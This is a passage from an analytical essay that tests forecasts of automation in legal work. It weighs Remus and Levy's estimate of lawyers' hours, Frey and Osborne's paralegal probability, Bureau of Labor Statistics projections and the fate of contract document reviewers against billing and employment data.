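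Remus and Levy also doubted that automation would mainly hurt junior lawyers. If the same savings rates apply to lawyers of every rank, hours fall by 16.7 percent for associates in their first two years, 14.0 percent for other associates and 12.1 percent for partners. The differences are small because junior associates also spend much of their time on fact investigation and communication, which Remus and Levy considered hard to automate. Partners do almost no document review, but they spend 31 percent of their time on legal analysis and strategy.

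### Whether document review had already left law firms

Document review took only 4.1 percent of hours, and Remus and Levy rejected the explanation that software had already replaced much of the work. Law firms did not use predictive coding widely until a federal judge approved it in 2012, and that year lawyers at the largest firms billed 6 percent of their time to document review.

Remus and Levy gave two other reasons for the low share. Their category covers only discovery, so lawyers who work on mergers or loans would record nothing under it, because the reading they do before a deal counts as due diligence. Clients had also spent more than a decade pushing law firms to send review to contract reviewers or offshore, and pushed harder after 2008. According to a newspaper report they cite, by 2011 a fifth of corporate legal departments refused to let first- or second-year lawyers work on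 their cases. Remus and Levy compare the shift in review work to the typing of doctors' dictated notes, which moved from American secretaries to offices in the Philippines and then to speech recognition software.

This explanation is plausible, since contract reviewers cost much less than associates. If it is right, the invoices miss many of the people whose jobs were most at risk. RAND's cost records fit the explanation less well, because outside law firms received about 70 percent of what the eight companies spent on producing documents. But the law firms may have hired contract reviewers themselves and passed on the cost, and RAND's cases were mostly older than the invoices.

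The 6 percent figure also leaves it unclear whether software was already replacing associates' review work by 2014. If the share was 6 percent in 2012 and averaged 4.1 percent from 2012 to early 2015, it was probably below 4.1 percent by the end. A drop of a third or more in about two years would be consistent with the software spreading quickly. However, Sky Analytics' customers changed from year to year, and the newer ones may have had fewer lawsuits.

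If it was, Remus and Levy counted some of the saving twice in their 13 percent estimate, because they assumed that none of these technologies had yet affected employment and then took 85 percent off the review hours that remained. But the choice of year makes little difference to the total. With the 2012 share of 6 percent, review would contribute 5.1 points instead of 3.5. To contribute 10 points, it would have to take up nearly 12 percent of hours, more than even the newest associates billed to it.

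### Why the number of lawyers can't settle the forecast

Remus and Levy assumed that clients would keep buying the same amount of legal work and that lawyers would use the software to finish sooner rather than to do a better job, so they counted every hour saved as a reduction in lawyers' hours. They called a constant volume of work unrealistic in the long run but plausible for the preceding years. Thomson Reuters' *2016 Report on the State of the Legal Market* (2016) described 2015 as the sixth year in a row of largely flat demand. Remus and Levy wrote that growth of 2.5 percent a year in the amount of legal work would offset the effect of automation.

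The forecast was about productivity, meaning how much legal work an hour of a lawyer's time produces, so the growth in the number of American lawyers since 2011 doesn't refute it. Some readers took it as a forecast about jobs. The Global Legal Post reported that lawyer employment would drop by slightly more than 13 percent if law firms automated. Remus and Levy had encouraged that reading by writing of an "employment loss." Levy was more careful when speaking to the reporter Pat Murphy, saying that computers could absorb about 2 percent of lawyers' work a year.

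Productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year would have been relatively fast. Remus and Levy noted that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had grown by slightly less than 1.5 percent a year over the previous decade. They argued against exaggerated claims about automation, yet their estimate implied that lawyers' productivity would improve faster than most other workers'.

Billing records can't test this directly because nobody counts units of legal work. Law firm analysts call total billable hours "demand" and billable hours per lawyer "productivity," but an economist would call neither of them output. If software lets a lawyer write a brief in five hours instead of ten, productivity doubles in the economist's sense but falls in the analysts' sense, unless the lawyer fills the other five hours with billable work.

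Billing records can test the forecast only together with its assumption. If clients had bought a constant amount of legal work and firms had adopted the software over the five years after 2015, billable hours would have fallen by about 13 percent by 2020.

### Billable hours from 2007 to 2026

The longest record comes from Peer Monitor, a Thomson Reuters service that collects financial data from large and midsize American law firms. Georgetown Law and Peer Monitor's *2017 Report on the State of the Legal Market* covers the decade after 2007. Billable hours typically grew by 4 to 6 percent a year before the recession, fell sharply in 2009, and were essentially flat from 2010 to 2016.

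Hours per lawyer fell 9 percent, from 134 a month in 2007 to 122 in late 2016. Associates' hours fell by only 3 percent, compared with 11 percent for equity partners, who share in the firm's profits, and about 20 percent for the senior and staff lawyers known as counsel. If software had caused the decline, associates, as the junior lawyers, should have lost the most hours. Georgetown Law and Peer Monitor partly attribute the pattern to firms employing fewer associates, which left more work for each one who remained.

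Hours per lawyer can also fall sharply for reasons unrelated to technology. They fell by 2.8 percent in the second quarter of 2016, the largest drop in three years, according to ABA Journal's *Law firm market 'stumbled' in second quarter* (2016). Billable hours had declined by only 0.9 percent, but firms had also hired more lawyers. That quarter's drop in hours per lawyer was larger than the one Remus and Levy expected from a year of automation.

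Litigation hours shrank throughout the decade except for one period in 2012, and the weakness began before the recession. Georgetown Law and Peer Monitor thought clients were probably reacting to the cost of lawsuits, which electronic discovery had driven up, but they offered no test of this explanation. If they were right, expensive document review had been suppressing litigation, and cheaper review might bring some of it back, as Bessen's argument requires.

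Total billable hours fell by 0.6 percent in 2016, the first annual decline since 2013 according to Thomson Reuters (2017). When Remus and Levy published the final version of their paper, it still seemed fair to assume that the volume of work would stay constant.

The estimate looks much worse now, because lawyers' billable hours have grown. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), based on 184 firms, puts average growth since the start of the 2010s at 0.6 percent a year. But in the third quarter of 2024, billable hours were up 3.6 percent from a year earlier and litigation hours were up 4.0 percent, according to Legal Support Network's *Law firms registered their seventh consecutive quarter of improvement* (2024). For 2025, the Thomson Reuters report gives growth as 1.9 percent in one passage and 2.5 percent in another. Even at the lower figure, 2025 was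 the third-best year since the financial crisis.

Quarterly figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2025 Law Firm Financial Index* (2025), *Q3 2025 Law Firm Financial Index* (2025), *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) and *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026). The table gives the change from the same quarter a year earlier. Negotiated rates are the hourly prices that firms and clients agree on, before any later write-offs.

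| Quarter | Billable hours | Hours per lawyer | Negotiated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | +1.6% | −1.3% | +7.4% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | +3.9% | +0.4% | +7.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +3.3% | +0.4% | +7.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | +2.7% | −0.4% | +7.0% |

Growth continued in the second quarter of 2026. Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) reported that 2026 was on course to be the strongest year for billable hours since 2021.

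Hours per lawyer barely changed over most of this period because firms hired about as fast as their work grew. They employed 2.9 percent more lawyers in 2025, the third year of historically strong hiring. Associates did not lose work to software either. At the end of 2025, they worked 1.55 hours for every hour equity partners worked, above the 2008 peak, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). The ratio is high partly because firms have kept their equity partnerships small.

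Billable hours did not fall by anything like 13 percent, so the combined forecast failed. Either clients bought more legal work than Remus and Levy assumed, or the software saved less time. If hours grew at the long-run average of 0.6 percent a year in the five years after 2015, and the software saved 13.7 percent, clients would have bought about 19 percent more legal work by 2020, or 3.6 percent more each year. That is possible given the growth rates before the recession, but the period began with a year of decline. More likely, firms had not adopted all of the software by 2020 and the saving was smaller. Remus and Levy chose a five-year period because law firms are slow to adopt technology, but even that may have been too short.

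Remus and Levy described how software could save lawyers time without reducing their total hours. How much work a lawyer puts into a lawsuit depends partly on what the other side does. If both sides finish document review sooner, each may spend the saved hours on more witnesses and more motions, because neither can risk doing less than its opponent. They expected software to reduce lawyers' hours mainly on routine work with no opponent, such as writing a will or setting up a company. On this view, faster discovery was unlikely to reduce total hours.

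The strong growth in 2025 is weak evidence about automation's effect. Thomson Reuters attributes the growth mainly to tariffs, trade disputes and upheaval in the federal government, which sent companies to their lawyers for advice.

### What rising rates can show about automation

Negotiated rates rose by 2.7 percent in 2015 and 2.9 percent in 2016, when the average was $463 an hour. In 2025 they rose by 7.3 percent, while inflation was about 3 percent.

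Faster work could produce such an increase. A firm that needs 2.5 percent fewer hours for a task can charge the client the same total by raising its rate by 2.6 percent. If firms had kept all the benefit of automation, their hourly rates would have risen while the total charge for each task stayed the same. According to Thomson Reuters, about 90 percent of what corporate clients spend on law firms is still billed at standard hourly rates, so a firm that keeps such a gain usually does so by raising its rate.

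Rates rise for many other reasons, though, and the timing suggests some of them. The current run of large increases began in 2021, long after predictive coding became available but before language models were publicly available. Inflation outpaced law firms' rate increases in 2022, and firms then raised rates faster to catch up. The largest firms shifted toward work for private equity funds, which pay very high fees, and well-known partners who left for smaller firms helped those firms charge more. Thomson Reuters found that firm leaders were not using efficiency from AI to justify higher prices and were worried about proving that they were still worth their current ones.

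Automation can also raise the average rate without anyone charging more, by removing the cheapest hours. Suppose, with invented prices, that a firm bills 4 percent of its hours to document review at $300 and the rest to other work at $600. Its average rate is $588. If software removes 85 percent of the review hours, the average rises 1.7 percent, to $598. That rise would happen only once, so it can't explain increases of 7 percent a year.

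The average firm's rate also doesn't measure what clients pay for an hour of legal work. In 2025, lawyers' standard rates averaged more than $1,000 an hour at the 100 highest-grossing American firms, while other firms charged around $600. Thomson Reuters reports that because many clients moved work to the cheaper firms, clients spent less per hour on the average legal service than in 2024, even though the average firm had raised its rates by 7.3 percent.

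Rising rates are good evidence against the claim that software left these firms with many more lawyers than they needed. Firms with such a surplus would have had trouble raising prices by 7 percent while adding staff. But this evidence covers only lawyers at large and midsize firms. There could be a surplus of contract reviewers at the same time, since they don't compete for the same work.

The share of fees that firms collect is another hint, because clients refuse to pay for some hours and firms write off others before sending the bill. Firms collected 94.6 percent of the value of their work at negotiated rates in 2007, 89.1 percent in 2016 and 90.3 percent in 2025. Most of the drop came before 2013, after the recession gave clients the power to question bills.

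Firms write off associates' work most heavily, and collected only 85.6 percent of its value in 2025. Thomson Reuters suggests that AI can remove these unpaid hours first, without reducing revenue. The uncollected 14.4 percent is about as large as the saving that Remus and Levy predicted, so a firm could in principle have automated that much of its associates' work and still collected the same fees. The share it collected would then have risen toward 100 percent. The share collected for all lawyers' work rose by just 1.2 points between 2016 and 2025, an increase that could have come from removing unpaid hours equal to 1.3 percent of all hours. Clients may have demanded larger write-offs in the same years, hiding some of the effect, and the group of firms in the data also changed.

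More recent collection figures are less favorable. Above the Law (2026) describes a Wells Fargo survey in which large firms' standard rates rose by more than 10 percent in the first half of 2026, but their realized rates rose by only 7.3 percent, compared with 9 percent a year earlier. Most of the difference came from work that firms had done but not yet been paid for, so it is too early to say whether clients will pay the higher rates in full.

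A better test of Remus and Levy's estimate would need invoices with task codes, like the ones from Sky Analytics, but from the same clients and law firms every year. Thomson Reuters divides billable hours by practice area and lawyers' rank, which doesn't separate document review from other work on a lawsuit. With task codes, one could compare lawsuits of similar size and see whether review hours had fallen by anything close to 85 percent. The total hours per lawsuit would show whether lawyers had spent the saved time on other work. The invoices would also have to include contract reviewers, because otherwise a firm that moved review from associates to contract reviewers would look as if it had automated the work.

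## Forecasts of paralegal jobs

Paralegals had more reason than lawyers to worry about software that sorts documents, because organizing and searching files is a larger part of their job. In 2013, economist Carl Frey and machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford University, gave paralegals a 94 percent probability of automation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, however, had projected that the number of paralegals would grow by 26 percent between 2008 and 2018.

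### What a probability of 0.94 means

Frey and Osborne's paper, *The Future of Employment*, estimated lawyers' probability of computerisation at about 0.035. Singulariki, a website that collects such estimates, puts paralegals' score in the 86th percentile of all occupations.

Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers met at a workshop in Oxford and labeled the 70 occupations they felt most sure about. They marked an occupation 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, on nine measures of what each job requires, including persuasion, negotiation, originality and manual dexterity. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a score, which was the probability that it belonged with those marked 1.

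The 0.94 therefore means that, on these nine measures, paralegals' work closely resembles work that the researchers thought computers could do. It does not mean that 94 percent of paralegals would lose their jobs, or that software could do 94 percent of their tasks. To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labeled occupations, and it predicted the labels of the other half well. That is evidence that the researchers labeled similar jobs alike, but not that they were right about what computers could do.

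The paper's discussion of legal work cites Markoff's article and repeats his example of Clearwell's software, so it is also not independent support for the 2011 predictions. But Frey and Osborne did not share Lynch's view of the whole sector. They expected automated research to help lawyers, whose jobs depended on creative and social skills that computers lacked.

Frey and Osborne gave no date, suggesting only that automation might become possible in perhaps a decade or two. If they meant that most paralegal jobs would be gone by 2023, they were wrong, because the occupation had grown. If they meant only that computers would be able to do the work, employment figures can't show whether they were right. Someone would have to test software on each task paralegals do. Even with a date and a clear outcome, one occupation would be a poor test of a probability, because a forecaster who assigns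 events a probability of 0.94 expects to be wrong about six times in a hundred.

A larger group of occupations gives a better test. In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel listed 27 occupations that prominent writers on automation had cited as vulnerable. Employment in the group rose by 7.5 percent from 2008 to 2018, compared with 6.6 percent for total employment. This is good evidence against rapid job losses in that decade, though it doesn't show what computers could do.

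Frey and Osborne deny that their paper predicted job losses. They wrote in 2013 that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated, and in 2018 that they had not meant to predict a collapse in employment, only to show how much work computers might be able to take over. Many readers missed the distinction, including Handel, whose article describes their best-known figure, that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk, as a forecast that the total number of jobs would fall by 47 percent in 20 years. Frey and Osborne's interpretation is fair to what they wrote, but it makes the score much less useful to someone deciding whether to train as a paralegal.

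### The Bureau's record on paralegals

The Bureau's projections have dates and numbers. Its economists project how many people each industry will employ and multiply that by the occupation's share of the industry's jobs. They adjust the share if they expect something such as new software to change it.

| Period | Jobs at the start | Jobs projected for the end | Projected growth | Latest or final count |
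|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 301,500 | 380,800 | +26.3% | 342,900 in 2018 |
| 2019–29 | 337,800 | 373,100 | +10.4% | 376,200 in 2024 |
| 2023–33 | 366,200 | 370,500 | +1.2% | 376,200 in 2024 |
| 2024–34 | 376,200 | 376,800 | +0.2% | 404,900 in 2025 |
| 2025–35 | 404,900 | 403,800 | −0.3% | |

Only the 2008–18 projection has reached its end date. Paralegal jobs grew by 13.7 percent, about half as much as the Bureau had expected, and ended up 37,900 below the projection. Part of that gap arose because the whole economy had 3 percent fewer jobs in 2018 than projected. If paralegals had held the share of all jobs that the Bureau expected, there would have been about 369,000 of them. Weak overall growth therefore explains about 12,000 of the missing jobs and leaves 26,000, or 7 percent, unexplained.

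The Bureau also overestimated growth in lawyers' jobs, but the weaker economy accounts for most of that error. Paralegals may have done worse because of e-discovery software, because clients refused to pay for their time, or because the Bureau overestimated how much work lawyers would pass down to them.

Handel's tables give both the projection and the outcome for 26 of the occupations that writers had called vulnerable. The median error was 12.6 percentage points, the same as the error for paralegals. The Bureau expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 3 percent, but it fell by 41 percent. It expected the number of interpreters and translators to grow by 22 percent, but it grew by 49 percent despite machine translation.

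Frey and Osborne argued that the Bureau's projections lag behind technology. The 2008–18 result for paralegals fits that criticism, but the later results so far do not. By 2024, paralegal employment had passed the level projected for 2029. The Bureau also projected almost no growth from 2023 to 2033 and from 2024 to 2034, and employment passed both projected levels within a year. Those two projections may still turn out to be right, since employment could fall again before 2033 or 2034.

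The 2025 figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*, a page on a commercial website that republishes the Bureau's data. An increase of 28,700 jobs, or 7.6 percent, in one year would also be remarkable for an occupation in which the Bureau expected the number of jobs to stay about the same.

### Two official counts that disagree

The Bureau's household survey (CPS) and employer survey (OEWS) differ widely on paralegal employment. The household figures in *Employed full time*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's online database, FRED, cover only full-time employees, while the employer figures include part-timers. Both leave out the self-employed.

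| Year | Household survey, full-time employees | Employer survey, all employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 338,000 | 252,250 |
| 2023 | 371,000 | 354,890 |
| 2024 | 380,000 | 367,220 |
| 2025 | 378,000 | 392,880 |
| Change, 2011–25 | +12% | +56% |

The employer figure for 2024 comes from *Paralegals and Legal Assistants salary* on bls-wages.pages.dev, another copy of Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The 2025 figure comes from Wagedex. Its job count is more credible because its median pay for May 2025, $62,890, matches the figure on the Bureau's own website.

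The household figures show 370,000 full-time paralegals in 2017, 413,000 in 2018 and 364,000 in 2019. Law firms are unlikely to have hired 43,000 paralegals in one year and dismissed 49,000 the next. As with the legal industry, the result depends on the starting year. Employment in 2025 was 378,000, which was 23 percent higher than in 2010 (307,000), 2 percent higher than in 2012 and 8 percent lower than in 2018.

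Since 2010 the household figure has risen or fallen by an average of 6.6 percent a year. If nearly all of that movement is sampling error, each figure is typically off by about 5 percent. By a rough calculation, an effect would then stand out only if two single years differed by at least about 15 percent, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. With three-year averages, the threshold is about 8 percent.

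The likely effect of e-discovery software is no larger than that. Suppose paralegals spent a fifth of their time on document review, which is a guess, and software removed 80 percent of that time in half of the work. The hours needed from them would fall by

0.20 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.08,

or 8 percent. The household series does show a slowdown of about this size. Full-time employment grew by 1.9 percent a year from 2000 to 2010. At that rate it would have reached about 408,000 in 2025, and the actual figure was 7 percent lower. Software may have caused the shortfall, but sampling error alone could also have produced it.

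The employer survey is much more precise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the standard error of the May 2023 count at 1.6 percent, so the true number was probably between about 344,000 and 366,000. Changes of more than about 4 percent between two distant years should be detectable. The 3.5 percent rise from 2023 to 2024 is near that limit, while the 7 percent rise the following year looks too large to be sampling error.

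Sampling error also can't explain why the employer count grew by 56 percent and the household count by 12 percent. In 2011, employers reported far fewer paralegals than the household survey found, even though the household figure leaves out part-timers. By 2025, employers reported more than the household survey did. A change in definition may be part of the reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* warns that the occupation had the same title as in the 2010 classification, but not necessarily the same content. Later counts may therefore include people whom the Bureau had previously put in other legal occupations. Employers may also have started giving the title to assistants and secretaries who took on more legal work.

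A third count, Data USA's *Paralegals & legal assistants*, shows growth from 379,236 in 2014 to 471,684 in 2024, or 24 percent. The household survey's full-time figure rose by only 6 percent over the same decade. None of the three sources shows the occupation shrinking, which is enough to reject a forecast that most paralegals would soon lose their jobs. But their growth figures differ far too much to reveal an effect of 8 percent.

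### Why there are fewer legal secretaries

Legal secretaries are the legal workers whose numbers did fall. They prepare letters and court papers, keep lawyers' calendars and file documents. By 2024 there were 156,300 of them, according to *National Employment Trends*, a page on the US government careers website O*NET OnLine.

Document review software is an unlikely cause of the decline in legal secretary jobs, because reviewing evidence was not a large part of the work. Ordinary office technology is a better explanation. Lawyers began typing their own drafts and emails, and courts began accepting filings online, so one secretary could support more lawyers. Vault, a careers guide, also attributes the decline to technology that took over filing and document preparation. Most of these changes came before language models.

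Law firms also sent administrative work to outside contractors to save money, and the Bureau's economists expected paralegals to take on more of the tasks that legal secretaries had done. To the extent that this happened, the decline in secretaries and the growth in paralegals were partly the same change. A firm that replaces a retiring secretary with a paralegal has one fewer secretary and one more paralegal, but the same total staff.

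Frey and Osborne's method gave paralegals and legal secretaries similar probabilities of automation. Singulariki rounds the legal secretaries' probability to 1.0 and puts it in the 97th percentile. The number of legal secretaries fell while the number of paralegals grew, so the score alone was a poor guide to employment. This may be because paralegals could move from sorting documents to preparing witnesses and exhibits, while secretaries whose lawyers did their own typing had fewer tasks to move to.

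The Bureau of Labor Statistics now gives AI as one reason for a further decline in legal secretary jobs. Its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects a loss of 9,000 of these jobs, or 5.8 percent, over the decade. Even with the 600 additional jobs it projected for paralegals, the two occupations' combined employment would fall by 1.6 percent.

### How the Bureau added AI to its projections

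When the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 10.4 percent more paralegal jobs for 2019–29, its economists did not regard technology as a major influence on the occupation. The Bureau projected growth of about 4 percent for 2022–32, according to South University's *US. Bureau of Labor Statistics on Paralegals and Assistants*. For 2023–33, it projected 1.2 percent.

Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain the 2023–33 figure. They expected language models to reduce the time lawyers and paralegals spent on documents, and to affect paralegals more than any other legal occupation. Lawyers would still have to check the software's output for errors and advise clients who preferred to talk to a person. The Bureau therefore projected 5.2 percent growth for lawyers.

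The adjustment for paralegals was small. Machovec and her colleagues expected employment in legal services, where about three-quarters of paralegals work, to grow by only 1.6 percent, partly because of AI. The Bureau expected employment in the whole economy to grow by 4 percent. If paralegals in legal services had kept pace with their industry and the rest with the whole economy, the number of paralegals would have risen by about 2.2 percent. The Bureau projected 1.2 percent, a difference of fewer than 4,000 jobs in ten years. Most of the slowdown thus came from the Bureau's low expectations for legal services, and the rest from the idea that firms would use fewer paralegals for the same work.

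The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its projected growth in paralegal jobs to almost zero for 2024–34. Its online careers handbook entry, *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, lists AI among the technologies that may limit growth by making research and document preparation faster. For 2025–35, Wagedex gives a projected decline of 0.3 percent, or 1,100 jobs. The Bureau expects all legal occupations together to grow by 2.9 percent over that decade, compared with 3.5 percent for all jobs.

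Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. The same survey shows a 7 percent increase in paralegal employment.

All these projections assume that technology advances at about its historical pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) explains that the Bureau assumes past relationships between output, productivity and jobs will continue, and departs from them only when it has convincing evidence. For example, it projected fewer jobs in photo processing when digital cameras were about to replace film. The Bureau says it is cautious because employers usually take a long time to change how they work.

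In the same release, the Bureau acknowledged that AI might make technology advance faster than in the past. If progress became much faster, it wrote, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results." It still assumed that technology would advance at its historical pace, because it had no data showing which industries would gain the most productivity and thought any adjustment would be highly speculative.

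The Bureau also assumes full employment in the final year of each projection. If AI made every industry equally more productive, the projected number of jobs would not change, because the economy would produce more with the same workers. Only uneven gains would move projected jobs from one industry to another. The projections therefore can't be used as evidence that AI won't cause mass unemployment, because the Bureau assumes it won't.

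Alongside the new projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high, by how much of their work AI could do or speed up. It combines three estimates of what AI could do with two measures of how people use Anthropic's and Microsoft's AI systems. The idea resembles Frey and Osborne's, but the Bureau stresses that a high category is not a forecast of job losses, lower pay or even adoption. The estimates of what AI could do are also well out of date, because they rely on systems available by the middle of 2023.

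The Bureau describes its projections as what would happen under its assumptions, not as forecasts, so if paralegal employment collapses by 2035, it can reply that technology advanced faster than it had assumed. That defense would be fair only if lawyers' and paralegals' productivity had grown unusually fast, and nobody measures their productivity well. A moderate error would not need that explanation, because if the Bureau is as accurate as it was for the 26 occupations in Handel's tables, there is about an even chance that the number of paralegals in 2035 will be outside the range of 353,000 to 455,000, even if AI does not speed up technological progress.

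## What happened to lawyers hired by the hour to review documents

The 2011 predictions fit contract reviewers better than anyone else in law. Most lawyers and paralegals do many tasks, but a contract reviewer reads documents for one case and needs a new assignment when the reading ends. Official statistics barely cover these lawyers, so the evidence comes mainly from court records, interviews, the legal press and price surveys.

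### How the work left law firms

Counsel on Call, an early agency, began in Nashville in 2000. Its founder had negotiated a more flexible schedule at her law firm after her third child was born, and other women lawyers wanted the same arrangement (Henderson 2017). By 2004, firms could hire large numbers of contract lawyers to classify digital documents at a much lower rate than associates, according to Remus and Levy's interviews. A few large cases could exhaust the local supply. When telecommunications mergers led to many government reviews in Washington, a Jones Day lawyer told the ABA Journal (*Surge Instead of Splurge*) that a rival firm had reportedly hired all the contract lawyers in the city and was recruiting in Los Angeles.

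ILTA, an association for law firms' technology staff, reported that nearly three-quarters of firms used contract lawyers for document review, a practice that had been rare not long before.

Specialized companies then took over whole projects. Integreon started in 1999, Pangea3 in 2004, Novus Law in 2005 and UnitedLex in 2006, according to Law21's *The end of the beginning*. Some used lawyers overseas and others stayed in the United States. Blackman (2013) points out in *How Legal Process Outsourcers Are Changing The Legal Market* that none of these companies were law firms, so the profession's ethics rules did not bind them. In a passage that Attorney at Work (2014) reprinted, Novus Law's founders estimated that large law firms would otherwise have done nearly 80 percent of its work. The founders had an interest in a high figure, but it is consistent with the low share of hours that large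 firms billed to document review.

All four companies were in business before Markoff's article appeared, which supports Remus and Levy's view that associates lost much of their review work to cheaper lawyers before software could take it.

After document review passed from associates to contract attorneys, much of it moved again, to lower-paying review centers in other cities. At first, contract reviewers often worked in the same building as the associates on the case and could talk to them, according to Above the Law's *3 Benefits of the Corporatization of Document Review for Contract Attorneys* (2014). Later that year, Above the Law's *The Viability of Contract Attorney Work in Big Cities* (2014) described law firms opening review centers in Wheeling, West Virginia, and Dayton, Ohio, while e-discovery companies opened theirs in Birmingham, Alabama, and Detroit. The article compared the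 low pay in these centers with that of a holiday job at Costco. It found "mostly just desperation" in the big cities, where reviewers had once had several offers at competitive rates.

Not everyone disliked the job. The Indiana Lawyer's *Use of contract attorneys rising in importance and stature* profiles a reviewer in Indianapolis who had tried family law and preferred document review, partly because it sometimes left several days a week free to spend with a new baby. Others had little choice. In 2009 the 250 largest American law firms laid off 5,259 lawyers, including 8.7 percent of their associates, according to a count that Remus and Levy cite. Many of them would have been competing for temporary work around the time agencies were looking for cheaper reviewers.

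### What reviewers earned

Pay figures are easier to find for individual projects than as an average. The headline of ABA Journal's *Lawyer's Lament* (2009) mentions pay of $23 an hour and pressure to review 80 documents an hour. Two lawsuits over unpaid overtime, both about work that began in 2012, provide more detail.

David Lola, a lawyer living in North Carolina, reviewed documents for the large New York firm Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom through an agency. According to his complaint, as summarized in a federal appeals court's ruling, he earned $25 an hour and worked 45 to 55 hours a week for 15 months, with no higher rate for overtime (Pooler, *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom*, 2015). At that rate, working 50 hours every week of the year would have paid $65,000. Junior associates' salaries could start at $160,000, and contract review jobs typically came without benefits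 (Insurance Journal, *N.Y. Law Firm Skadden May Be Required to Pay Overtime*, 2015).

William Henig reviewed documents in New York for another large firm, Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, at a flat $35 an hour, according to a trial judge's ruling in *Henig v. Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan* (Abrams, 2015). The agency advertised about two months of work at 57 to 60 hours a week. Henig worked 297 hours between August 16 and October 16, an average of about 34 a week, and earned about $10,400, much less than the advertised hours would have paid.

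Henig reviewed 12,938 documents at about 44 an hour, which cost 80 cents a document in wages. The law firm also had to pay for the agency's margin, supervision and further checks. Even so, the reading was far cheaper than Verizon's review, which cost $8.50 a document but probably covered more than a first reading. Cheap reviewers also made software less valuable to clients, because a program that spared Henig a document saved only 80 cents in wages, compared with $8.50 for Verizon.

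Consumer prices rose by roughly 40 percent from 2012 to early 2026. To match that increase, Lola's rate would have had to reach about $35 an hour and Henig's about $49. ComplexDiscovery's *The Human Core of eDiscovery* (2025), an article in a trade publication, puts the usual rate for American contract lawyers at $30 to $50 an hour. Reviewers' pay has roughly kept pace with inflation if they receive that amount, but it has probably fallen in real terms if that is what agencies charge, because agencies keep part of it.

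Falling pay would be poor evidence that software displaced reviewers. The 2009 layoffs increased the number of lawyers looking for work, and moving review work to cheaper cities would have lowered the average rate even if no firm had bought the software. Remote work later let agencies recruit from anywhere.

### Whether document review is legal practice

Lola's lawsuit depended on whether the job was legal work. Federal law generally requires employers to pay one and a half times the usual rate for hours beyond 40 a week, but it exempts licensed lawyers who are actually practicing law. For Lola, overtime pay would have added $125 to a 50-hour week that paid $1,250. Lola argued that the exemption did not apply because the job involved no legal judgment. It consisted of looking for search terms the firm supplied, putting documents into preset categories and sometimes drawing black boxes over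 parts of them.

A trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that any document review counts as practicing law in North Carolina. The appeals court disagreed. It relied partly on a 2008 opinion by the state's bar, which had allowed lawyers to send document review to foreign assistants who had no American license, as long as the assistants did not exercise independent legal judgment. The court inferred that practicing law requires at least a little such judgment. At the hearing, both sides had agreed that a person is not practicing law if a machine could perform all of their tasks.

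The court had to assume that Lola's complaint was true, and held only that the job as described might not be legal practice. Skadden and the agency then settled with Lola and two other reviewers for $75,000 in total, according to the ABA Journal's *Skadden, staffing agency OK payment of $75K to doc-review lawyer trio*.

Five months after the appeals court's ruling, Henig lost his case. Judge Ronnie Abrams had evidence about Henig's work as well as the complaint. Henig had marked 1,845 documents as privileged and had written comments questioning whether some others were. Abrams conceded that much document review is repetitive and banal, but concluded that "all of it is the practice of law."

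OnLabor, a blog on labor law, argues that the two rulings left no clear line between exempt and non-exempt work. It also points out a perverse incentive to hire lawyers: paralegals generally qualify for overtime, so in a long week a licensed lawyer at a flat rate can cost less per hour. The overtime rules may therefore have sent some contract review jobs to lawyers, and a change in those rules could move the jobs to paralegals without any change in technology.

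Simon, Lindsay and colleagues (2018) examine a further consequence of the agreement about machines in Lola's case in an article on lawyers' monopoly over legal work. If a task stops being legal practice once a machine can do all of it, better software by definition reduces the range of work that counts as legal practice. A forecast of lost legal jobs then needs to specify whether document review counts as legal work. Canadian companies faced the same question. *Is document review legal work?* (Nevin, 2014) describes an accounting firm that bought a Toronto law firm specializing in review and denied that the work was legal.

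If Lola described the job accurately, his account is also evidence that software did not quickly replace these lawyers. Computers could already find search terms when Blair and Maron tested them in 1985. In 2012 a leading law firm was still paying a lawyer to look for such terms, so a machine's ability to do the task was not enough to eliminate the job.

### Why official counts miss reviewers

The closest thing to an official count is in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2011 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, which cover employment services, the industry that includes staffing agencies. Employers in that industry reported 10,560 people in legal occupations, but the table has no row for lawyers. Subtracting the legal occupations it does list, such as paralegals and title examiners, leaves about 5,380 people, most of them presumably lawyers. That was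 less than 1 percent of the 571,000 lawyers in the whole survey, so the national figure would not have changed noticeably even if agencies had dismissed all of them.

Many of the 5,380 may not have been reviewers either. The table's average wages imply that they earned about $50 an hour, twice what Lola received the following year. A few very well-paid lawyers could have raised the average, but it is at least as likely that many of the group did other temporary legal work. Agencies may also have reported some reviewers as paralegals or legal support workers, who averaged $27 and $28 an hour. The definition of lawyers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2020* would have allowed this, since it covers people who represent clients, draw up legal documents or advise on transactions, and does not mention document review.

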